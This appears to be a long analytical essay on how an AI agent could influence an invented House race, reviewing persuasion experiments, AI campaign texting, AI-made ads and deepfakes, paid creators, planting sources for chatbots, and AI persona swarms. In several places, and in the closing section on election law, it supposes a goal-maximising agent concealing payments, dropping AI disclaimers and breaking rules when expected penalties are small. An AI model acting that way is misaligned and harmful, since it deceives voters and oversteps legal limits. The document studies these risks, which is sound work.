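An average shift of 3 points on a preference scale could mean that three people in a hundred swung completely from one candidate to the other, or that all hundred became slightly less hostile to a candidate they would still vote against. Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day.

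| Country | Candidate the AI supported | Gain in stated votes (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

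These gains are somewhat larger than a campaign could expect, because they come from comparing people whose AI supported the candidate with people whose AI supported the rival. Most of the voters a campaign doesn't reach will have talked to nobody. Comparing each American participant's answers before and after the conversation gives smaller gains, of 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

The American results are probably the best guide to the invented race, because American party loyalties are strong. But voters know much less about a candidate for the House than they knew about Trump, so the AI has more to tell them. Facts seem to matter a good deal. In Canada, telling the AI to avoid facts and evidence cut Poilievre's gain by 6.9 points.

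The conversations also affected whether people said they would vote. When the AI supported an American's preferred candidate, that person's stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points. When it argued for the other side, the likelihood didn't measurably fall. Polite arguments about policy would therefore not give an agent an easy way to discourage the rival's supporters from voting.

The second study, by Hackenburg and colleagues in Science, covered 707 political issues. It found that personalisation adds little, and it compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. The most effective was post-training, or further training after a model has learned to write. The researchers trained models on examples of successful persuasion or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to work. Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them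 up to 27% more persuasive. Vargiu and Nai report that ten times as much computing power in the original training added only about 1.6 percentage points. They also report that the strongest combination of methods moved opinion by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start, although it made the model less accurate.

A campaign could therefore train a cheaper model on its own conversations with voters instead of using the most powerful model available, provided it could tell which conversations had worked.

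### Why AI does better than people

Campaigns already employ people to talk to voters, so the agent also needs to know whether an AI would do the job better. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several groups of people in the experiments that led up to their study of charity donations. British participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

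| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any of these groups. The researchers gave the debaters, who included four world champions, several advantages. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their old conversations. No individual in any group did better than the AI once the researchers allowed for chance.

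The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did only as well as the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was.

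This matters for a campaign because people rarely read 300-word text messages. Tom Carroll, who runs the AI texting company Convos, told NPR that the long political text is over. His company's bots introduce themselves in a sentence, ask a question and answer within 30 seconds. An AI that keeps its messages that short may lose much of its lead over a good human. The experiment limited speed and length together, so a fast bot with short messages might keep some of that lead. Even if it kept none, an AI as persuasive as a coached debating champion would be useful because it can talk to thousands of people at once.

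The effects shrink with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the invented race, conversations in the first month would therefore have little effect by November. But the agent, unlike a human campaign, would have the capacity to talk to the same people again in the last weeks.

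### From opinions to actions

A campaign needs its supporters to vote as well as agree with it, and the methods that change opinions are not the best ones for getting people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

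The models and instructions that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight methods for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, building up from small commitments to larger ones added 20.6, and letting the AI combine all the methods added 23.7. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

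So the agent should give undecided voters facts about the candidates, and it should help supporters who often skip elections plan when to vote and how to get there. But neither result measures votes. Participants could sign the petition in a minute or two, right after the conversation and on the same device, while a voter has to remember the conversation days later and may have to take time off work.

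### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these AI experiments, people had agreed to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to bring up politics itself (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*).

Researchers built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 participants at random into three groups. For the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this at most once per conversation, and only when the argument fit naturally, such as after a question about jobs or money. The second and third groups used the normal chatbot, but the third also had one openly persuasive conversation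 about basic income at the end. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks, ending in late September 2026.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

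Measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people's opinions vary, a single open conversation changed opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion. The 21-point change has a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 25. The interval for the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7, which includes zero, so the covert chatbot may not have won any "votes" for its side.

The main difficulty was that the chatbot rarely had a reason to mention basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested questions about money to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

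Exposure in this sense explains only part of the result. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the people who heard it because they were in that group had changed their views as much as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the observed effect. But a typical covert conversation contained only 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants whose everyday questions offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose questions offered few, but their views changed no more. A campaign needs people to stay in a conversation about its candidate, since passing mentions don't seem to have the same effect.

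The same kind of instruction worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured social media. The participants' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and most of the change remained three weeks later.

Participants also noticed the covert persuasion. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. An AI company that tried this would risk losing customers. If it made the chatbot argue more forcefully, users and outside auditors would detect the persuasion more easily.

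Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, and they would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election. Chatbots also have few chances to persuade voters, because users seldom talk to them about elections. About 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' platform concerned the midterms, and the researchers cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. However, the measured effect may be too low, because the researchers deliberately restrained the chatbot and gave it no special training in persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study.

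Small effects could still matter, since a shift of 1 percentage point among 300,000 voters would give the agent 3,000 of the 3,001 conversions it needs. But the campaign doesn't own a doctored chatbot, and someone would have to persuade every voter in the district to use the same one for weeks.

A campaign that texts voters says at the start that it wants to talk about the election. Unlike a company that steers its users, it doesn't have to wait for someone to mention jobs, and it can have the full conversation with everyone who replies. Being open about its purpose does little to weaken its persuasion, since participants in the open conversation recognised that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and still changed their minds. The campaign's disadvantage is that its texts arrive from an unknown number and recipients can ignore them, whereas the company already has its users' attention.

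### AI texting in 2026

The largest well-documented attempt took place before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor, used a Convos chatbot to text voters it had identified as undecided. The texts identified the sender as a virtual assistant and invited questions about Taylor's record. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group said over 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000, or about 0.9%, responded.

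Taylor won easily, but the result doesn't show whether the chatbot helped. If the chatbot converted 4% of those who replied, it moved about 400 votes statewide.

Convos worked with about ten campaigns in 2025. It hoped to work with 100 or more in 2026 and had reached roughly half that number by July. According to Deseret News (2026), Convos's chatbots rely on material such as the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points. Voters can text the number at any time during the campaign, so some who ignore the first message may reply later.

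The reply rates companies quote are hard to compare. Vector Political's 5–10% is much higher than the rate in Wisconsin, but by the company's own count only about 1% of its texts led to conversations. Vector's two figures could both be true if it texts each person several times, or if many replies just ask it to stop. Andrew Missey, who builds this kind of technology, gives a hypothetical example in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026) in which 100,000 messages bring 20,000 replies, a far higher rate than any the companies have reported.

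Missey's main argument is stronger than his example. He writes that sending texts was already cheap, but campaigns lacked people to answer the replies. If 20,000 voters reply and each conversation lasts 14 minutes, answering them takes about 4,700 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. A House campaign would have to take those hours from other volunteer work, such as canvassing, while an AI could handle all the conversations in an afternoon.

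Candidates give similar reasons. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people didn't want. He said using AI to text voters was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He did it because he wanted people to feel the campaign was listening to them, and it didn't have enough staff and volunteers to talk to them all. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that the technology lets campaigns do more with fewer resources.

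Other people in the business are doubtful. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win supplies texting tools to progressives, told NPR that voters could get a chatbot to say something horrific in the candidate's name. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, said political texts used to work until campaigns sent too many, and AI won't fix a channel people already hate. If she is right, reply rates will fall further as more campaigns copy Wisconsin. One woman in Ohio told NPR she was getting up to five political texts a day.

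### From phone numbers to votes

Suppose that the campaign in the invented race has mobile numbers for 200,000 voters who don't already support its candidate. The number of conversions is

phone numbers × share who reply × share of those converted.

The reply rate might be anywhere from 1%, as in Wisconsin, to 10%, the top of Vector's range. A conversion rate of 2% is close to the American results in Lin and colleagues' experiment, and 4% allows for better models since 2024 and a less familiar candidate.

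| Reply rate | People who reply | Conversions at 2% | Conversions at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 40 | 80 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 200 | 400 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 400 | 800 |

The agent needs 3,001 votes. In the best case, talking to voters one at a time gains about a quarter of that and raises the chance of winning from 31% to 36%. In the worst case, it makes almost no difference. The reply rate in Wisconsin suggests the true effect is closer to the worst case.

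The agent would text voters anyway, because it is cheap. If the messages and computing cost $20,000, each conversion would cost $500 in the worst case and $25 in the best, well below the limit of $1,333. As with the letter about neighbours, each further round of messages would help less. If every round brought half as many new replies as the one before, even an endless series would only double the total, to 1,600 conversions in the best case, and the repeated messages would annoy a great many people.

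To win by texting alone, the campaign would need 10% of people to reply and 15% of those to change sides. A 15% conversion rate is conceivable, since one open conversation moved support for a basic income payment by 21 percentage points. At that rate, 20,000 replies would bring 4,200 conversions and win the race. But few Americans feel strongly about basic income, and neither party is closely identified with it. Choosing a member of Congress means choosing a party, and Kalla and Broockman found people hardest to move on that choice. An agent working on a ballot measure or a primary would have a better chance.

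Even 2% may be too high for people who choose to answer a campaign's text. In the experiments, researchers paid a broad mix of people to have the conversation. Someone who replies to a political text without being paid probably cares more about politics than most, and Velez and colleagues note that such people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change. Some who reply will already be supporters, and others will be opponents who want an argument. The undecided voters whom the campaign most wants to reach may delete the message. The agent can still help supporters plan their vote, though each one it brings to the polls is worth only half a conversion.

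The agent would have trouble finding out whether its texts were working. It could text half the list and survey both halves later, but 800 conversions among 200,000 people would make a difference of only 0.4 percentage points, and a survey of 10,000 people would have a standard error of about 1 point. A better test would compare only the people who reply, with half talking to the persuasive AI and half to a neutral one that answers questions about how to vote. If 20,000 people replied and all answered a later survey, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, small enough to detect an effect of 2 to 4 points. With 2,000 replies it would be over 2 points, and the agent could reach election day without knowing whether its conversations had won any votes.

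## Influencing what voters see in advertising, news and social media

A voter who deletes the campaign's texts still watches television, scrolls through social media and may ask a chatbot about the candidates. The agent has four ways to influence what this voter sees. It can buy advertising that carries the campaign's name. It can earn news coverage by giving journalists something to report. It can own or pay outlets and commentators that look independent. And it can fake public support by inventing people who praise the candidate online.

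Human campaigns and their allies have done all four. Each involves making material and then getting people to notice it. AI makes the material much cheaper to produce, but voters have no more time for politics than before. For this reason, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that AI content is unlikely to have strong direct effects on voters, who are already overwhelmed with messages during elections. It could matter more in a House race, which usually attracts far fewer messages than a presidential one.

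### What an advertisement is worth

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, repeated the same experiment week after week during the 2016 presidential campaign. Across 59 experiments, they showed 34,000 people either one of 49 campaign advertisements or an unrelated advertisement. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, though the latter effect could have been due to chance. The effects were similar for attack and positive advertisements, for viewers of both parties, inside and outside battleground states, and early and late in the campaign.

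If all 300,000 voters in the invented race saw one such advertisement and the effect lasted until they voted, it would bring 2,100 conversions, 901 short of what the agent needs. In practice, many voters would miss it, the effect would fade, and the rival would be advertising too. On the other hand, people already knew a great deal about the 2016 presidential candidates. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied television advertising in elections from 2000 to 2018 and found much larger effects in lower-profile contests than in presidential ones.

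Making advertisements is usually a small part of what a campaign spends on advertising. If the campaign makes five at $20,000 each and spends $2 million showing them, an AI that made them for free would save $100,000, enough for 75 conversions at $1,333 each. The saving matters more to a campaign that couldn't otherwise afford a professional advertisement, which is why the Brennan Center expects AI to help small campaigns compete with larger ones.

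Because advertisements are cheap to produce, the agent can also choose from more of them. Hewitt and colleagues studied 146 campaign experiments and found small but meaningful differences between advertisements. They also found that common theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which would do best. Suppose that advertisements convert 0.7% of viewers on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points between them. The best of five would convert about 1.05%, and the best of 100 about 1.45%. With 150,000 viewers, that would be roughly 1,570 conversions for the best of five and 2,180 for the best of 100.

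Finding the best advertisement is hard, however. To measure one advertisement's effect on voting intentions with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, the agent would need at least 28,000 viewers. Testing 100 would take 2.8 million, over nine times the number of people expected to vote. The agent could recruit viewers from elsewhere, discard the weakest drafts using simulated voters, and reduce the number of viewers needed by measuring each person's opinion before and after they see the advertisement. AI would make the 100 advertisements much cheaper to produce, but the agent would still have to find people to test them on.

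### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted the AI-made advertisements it could identify as the campaign went on.

| Count | Advertisements | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 election cycle | Not given | Under $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
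| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |

The 2026 figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), which also gives the 2024 figure. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a final total over 3,000 times the 2024 total.

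The researchers relied on AI disclaimers, news reports and their own checks for AI visuals, so they must have missed advertisements that used AI less visibly. They probably missed some in 2024 too. Part of the growth may come from people looking harder, but a rise from thousands of dollars to $187 million is too large for that to explain fully.

Deck writes that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups, but their share was 81% in the October count. To reach 90% in under four weeks, Republicans would have had to release about 200 more advertisements while nobody else released any. The 90% therefore probably refers to spending. In September, the Republican share of spending was already slightly higher than the Republican share of advertisements.

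The totals are estimates of what sponsors paid to show the advertisements, so they mostly measure the price of reaching an audience. Identified AI advertisements made up less than about 5% of spending on political advertising. Sponsors of all kinds had spent almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), and they spent nearly $1 billion more on Senate races alone between 8 September and 11 October, according to its *2026 Elections* (2026).

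Javaid concluded after the election that they hadn't swayed voters. The election results alone can't show whether that's right, because most of the sponsors belonged to a party that was losing for other reasons. The experiments on ordinary advertising are better evidence, and they give little reason to expect that changing how a campaign makes its pictures would change many votes.

Using AI in an advertisement could even lose the sponsor votes. Greenwood cites a poll in which 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to create a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected even to an AI version of the candidate's own voice. A study covered in Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* found that viewers distrusted candidates who used AI in their advertisements. However, up to 37% of participants didn't recall seeing the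 AI disclaimer, and only 27% of the advertisements in the October count had one. An agent would have a reason to leave the disclaimer off wherever the law allowed.

The Los Angeles mayoral race is the case critics cite most. Supporters of Spencer Pratt widely shared cartoonish AI videos of him, and another video in the race ended with a statement that it was made without AI. Washington Monthly (2026) treats Pratt's campaign as a cautionary tale but warns against drawing broad conclusions from one race. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that the videos mainly reached influencers who already liked Pratt, which may bring money and followers but few local votes. An agent could use the money, but it would have to avoid treating views as evidence of persuasion.

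### The Ossoff and Talarico deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic AI-made videos or recordings of people saying or doing things they never said or did. The best-known deepfakes of the midterms attacked two Democratic Senate candidates, Jon Ossoff of Georgia and James Talarico of Texas.

In November 2025, the Republican congressman Mike Collins released a video in which a deepfake of Ossoff says he voted to keep the government shut down and has only seen a farm on Instagram. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a Texas video in which the National Republican Senatorial Committee had a lifelike AI version of Talarico read posts he had actually written years before. The label "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner. The committee's spokesperson said Democrats were panicking at hearing Talarico's own words.

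Later videos misrepresented Talarico more. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, examined six that the conservative group Citizens for Sanity posted in June. In one, he wears a dress and sings about transgender children to a tune from The Sound of Music. Another shows him rolling out a welcome mat at the border but omits that he had also called for a lock on the door.

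Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Tuquero that such videos once required something like a film studio. That cost prevented most campaigns from making them. Showing them to voters is still expensive. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), Citizens for Sanity put a six-figure sum into its campaign. By 22 June, the videos had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times, in a state with over 18 million registered voters.

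A shocking video can also attract attention for free. The Bulwark describes how this left Talarico's campaign to choose between condemning the video, which would draw more people to it, and keeping quiet, which might let it spread unanswered. A goal-maximising agent would value a deepfake partly for forcing that choice on the rival.

In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says viewers who know a video is fake might still feel negatively about a politician they have watched behaving badly in it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thought a similar advertisement by Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, was an unnecessary risk, because the real quotes would have worked without the backlash against AI. Talarico won the seat despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. The videos may have reduced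 his margin or helped him.

Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that he worries less about people being fooled than about politicians dismissing real recordings as fake. Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers Reuters interviewed, and his colleagues tested such denials in experiments on over 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support among people who had read about it, but not among people who had seen it on video. The experiments took place before realistic fakes became common, so a denial may now work against video too. Denying a real recording would take the agent almost no effort, because it wouldn't have to make a video.

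Other uses are harmless. In Illinois, the former congressman Bobby Rush, whose vocal cords had been damaged by cancer, endorsed a candidate in an AI version of his own voice and said in the advertisement that he had asked for it (Caldwell, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns*).

### Coverage that a campaign earns

Donald Trump's 2016 campaign is the usual example of earned coverage. The firm mediaQuant estimated that he had received almost $1.9 billion worth of free coverage by the end of February 2016. He had spent about $10 million on advertising by then. News coverage can change what people talk about. In an experiment published in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small news outlets to publish stories on chosen subjects in randomly selected weeks. They didn't measure votes, but they found that extra discussion of the subject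 on Twitter over the following week amounted to about 63% of a normal day's volume.

Press releases have always been easy to produce, so the main constraint is how many stories reporters have time to cover and are willing to run. An AI agent could write a separate release for every town in the district, with local figures on rents, and answer reporters' questions in seconds. A newsroom with two reporters might welcome this until every other campaign started doing the same. The agent can't make a dull candidate newsworthy by sending more releases, but it could suggest a publicity stunt or start a public dispute.

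### Owned outlets and paid commentators

Metric Media, a network with ties to conservatives, ran about 1,300 websites in 2020 that looked like local newspapers. The New York Times found that Republican groups and corporate public relations firms had ordered some of the articles. On the Democratic side, Courier Newsroom uses money from liberal donors to publish state news sites, and it has paid to promote the sites' stories on Facebook.

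Few people read the imitation newspapers. Ryan Moore and colleagues tracked the web browsing of a panel of Americans during the 2020 election and estimated that just under 4% of adults visited such a site. A partisan outlet with a large audience can win many more votes. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns where cable carried Fox News by 2000 with towns where it didn't, and estimated that the channel had raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. In the invented race, half a point would be 1,500 conversions. But Fox News was a national television channel that had four years to find viewers, while the agent has ten months.

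AI removes most of the cost of filling a site with articles. Researchers at Clemson University studied DC Weekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as a Washington newspaper. After the site began using AI to rewrite articles in 2023, it published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. Some ordinary local news sites may also be using AI to produce articles. Deck points to an investigation by the news site Billy Penn into several Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites, one of which had published stories under the names of journalists who hadn't written them. Nothing in that case suggests a political motive, but it shows that it can be hard for readers to tell who wrote their local news, or whether a person wrote it at all.

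Campaigns can also pay influencers for access to the audiences they already have. Michael Bloomberg's 2020 presidential campaign paid popular Instagram accounts to post jokes about him. In 2025, Wired reported that a programme funded by a liberal group was paying Democratic-leaning creators up to $8,000 a month and restricting what they could say about the arrangement. American prosecutors alleged in 2024 that employees of the Russian broadcaster RT had secretly sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that paid well-known right-wing commentators. The commentators said they hadn't known where the money came from.

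There is good evidence that social media creators can change people's political views. Chmel, Kim and colleagues encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December 2024, and paid some of them for passing quizzes on the content. The paid followers moved to the left on policy, and those following creators who mainly discussed politics also changed their views of the parties and their voting choices. Creators who seldom discussed politics had a larger effect per political video, apparently because people trusted them more. However, the researchers paid people for their attention, which a campaign would have to attract in other ways.

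AI makes small deals with creators practical, though it doesn't make their audiences' trust much cheaper to buy. An agent could find and negotiate with 200 local creators, when a human team would only have time for the ten most famous. A goal-maximising agent would probably prefer creators not to mention the payment, because the audience might trust a paid opinion less.

### What chatbots tell voters

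Campaigns have begun trying to influence the answers chatbots give about candidates. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey that found 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Many more see the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. People mostly ask for facts, such as the date of the election, and much less often ask whom to vote for.

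AI models' answers about elections depend heavily on which sources the models find. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) examined 3,481 links that ChatGPT and Google's AI cited in answer to questions about voting and candidates in early 2026. State and local governments accounted for 41.5% of the links, trustworthy non-profits for 23.6% and Wikipedia for 12.3%. Another 7.6% led to sites such as Reddit and YouTube, which mix reliable and unreliable material. The models relied much more on Wikipedia for questions about candidates. ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor contained an average of 5.6 Wikipedia links, and 89% of those answers omitted at least one candidate.

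People who monitored chatbots in California were surprised by some of the sources the models used, according to Higher Ground Labs. The models relied heavily on local non-profit newsrooms and often cited public Facebook posts and comments. They constantly cited the state's page of candidate statements, although only one of the four candidates for governor in the study had submitted one. They also used profiles on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, but campaigns tend to neglect these profiles.

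Campaign advisers call this work generative engine optimisation, after the search engine optimisation that companies use to rank higher on Google. Most of it is ordinary publishing, such as submitting an official statement, completing a Ballotpedia profile, putting detailed policies on the campaign website and talking to local reporters. The models make good use of long, substantial documents that few voters would finish. Voters' limited attention therefore matters less here than in advertising, and the agent gains more from being able to produce text easily. The material reaches a voter only if the voter asks a model a relevant question and the model relies on the source.

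A little-known candidate for the House may have only a few pages written about them, so each new page could change a chatbot's answer a good deal. If 8% of the voters in the invented race asked a chatbot about it, that would be 24,000 people. If better sources led one in 100 of them to change sides, the agent would convert 240 voters with a few days' work. This estimate is probably optimistic, because chatbots persuade people well when they argue for a candidate, and an accurate summary of both candidates' policies isn't an argument for either.

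A campaign goes from honest publishing to planting when its claims are false or when it hides that it is behind them. In 2006, staff of the Massachusetts congressman Marty Meehan admitted replacing his Wikipedia article with an official biography, which removed a mention of his broken promise to limit his time in office. Even if the new text was accurate, the edit misled readers, who expect a campaign to have no hand in the article. A campaign's articles in an imitation local newspaper mislead readers in the same way. A chatbot can make this worse by combining such an article with others into one confident answer, so that voters never see the page that might have made them suspicious.

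The evidence on how well planting works is conflicting. The pro-Russian Pravda network published millions of articles in 2024 that few people read, and many researchers think it wrote them for AI models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found false claims in only 5% of answers, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets hadn't covered. The second result suggests that false material succeeds mainly where no better source exists, which is the case for many questions about House candidates.

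### Faked supporters and AI swarms

Faking public support used to require many workers. In 2020, the Washington Post reported that teenagers in Arizona were being paid to post near-identical conservative messages on social media for Turning Point Action, a pro-Trump group. Facebook removed 200 accounts and banned Rally Forge, the marketing firm that ran the operation.

Russia's Internet Research Agency had done the same on a larger scale in 2016, with hundreds of employees posing as Americans. Eady and colleagues (2023) matched its Twitter posts to a survey of about 1,500 users. 1% of the users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of the views. The researchers found no measurable link between seeing the posts and changes in opinions or votes.

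*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a January 2026 paper in Science by 22 researchers, argues that AI will make such operations far more capable. The researchers define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled personas that keep stable identities and memories, coordinate with each other and adapt to how people respond. One operator could run thousands of these personas and use millions of small tests to find the most persuasive messages, according to UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy*. The researchers mainly fear a false consensus, in which people adopt a view because everyone around them seems to hold it.

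People respond to signs of approval. In a 2013 experiment on a news discussion site, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor added a single positive vote to randomly chosen comments as soon as they appeared, which raised the comments' final ratings by 25% on average. But rating a comment more highly is a much smaller change than switching sides in an election.

Full-scale swarms were still theoretical when the paper appeared, though some of their components were already in use. In its report on misuse of Claude in early 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that ran over 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each persona should like, share or ignore a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that a marketing company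 in the Philippines had used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. In a 2024 report on five covert operations, OpenAI had found no sign that its models helped any of them reach a meaningfully larger audience.

These reports show only what the companies caught on their own systems. An operator using an openly available model would leave them no records, and the most skilful operations are the least likely to appear. In one case, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI personas to post over 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The personas went unnoticed for months, until the researchers disclosed them in 2025. Their draft claimed that the AI had changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters. But the forum's users, unlike most voters, had come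 to hear opposing arguments.

Detecting fake accounts depends more on how they behave together than on how a single comment reads. Platforms look for accounts that appear at the same time, push the same claims or share technical traces, so a group of accounts that varied its timing and wording would be harder to find. A House district offers some protection, because a persona that claims to live in a small town may meet neighbours who went to the school it names and could notice that its story is false.

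A convincing fake persona has to hold conversations for months, so labour used to limit this kind of deception. AI removes more of that labour here than in advertising, but the personas still need people to listen to them. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist who worked on the Science paper, expects people to trust unknown voices on social media less as swarms of these personas spread. That would help celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to get through. The campaign's real volunteers would have more trouble being believed, even if their own candidate's agent never created a fake account.

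## Tactics at the edge of election law

Creating fake supporters online may break a law or only a platform's rules, depending on who pays, what the accounts say and which state they say it in. An agent ordered to win would have reason to find out which rules apply. Campaign tactics fall into four groups on this basis.

| Legal position | Examples |
|---|---|
| Lawful | Canvassing, advertising under the campaign's own name |
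| Lawful but widely thought unfair | Letters that list the neighbours' voting records, openly backing a minor candidate to split the rival's vote |
| Of disputed legality | Challenging thousands of voter registrations at once, posting an unlabelled deepfake where the state's deepfake law is before the courts |
| Unlawful but seldom punished before the vote | Secretly paying a minor candidate to run, robocalls in a faked voice |

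A legal dispute can easily outlast an election. In early 2026, Senator John Cornyn's campaign released an AI-made music video that showed Ken Paxton, his opponent in the Texas primary, engaged in corruption and adultery. The soundtrack parodied "Love Shack" by the B-52s. The band called the use of the song illegal and demanded that it stop, as Caldwell reports. American copyright law protects a parody that mocks the song itself more readily than one that uses the song to mock somebody else, so the band may have had a case. But a court would probably not have ruled before Texans voted.

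### How the agent would price a penalty

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender compares the gain from a crime with the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. A goal-maximising campaign agent would do the same sum in votes. It breaks a rule if

votes gained > chance of a penalty × votes the penalty costs.

Suppose a tactic would improve the candidate's margin in the invented race by 1,500 votes, and the legal fine for it is $500,000. In the earlier budget example, the last $500,000 the campaign spends improves its margin by about 500 votes.

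| What may happen | Chance | Cost in votes | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign pays the fine before the election | 30% | 500 | 150 |
| The campaign pays the fine after the election | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Voters find out before the election | 30% | 6,000 | 1,800 |
| Voters find out after the election | 30% | 0 | 0 |

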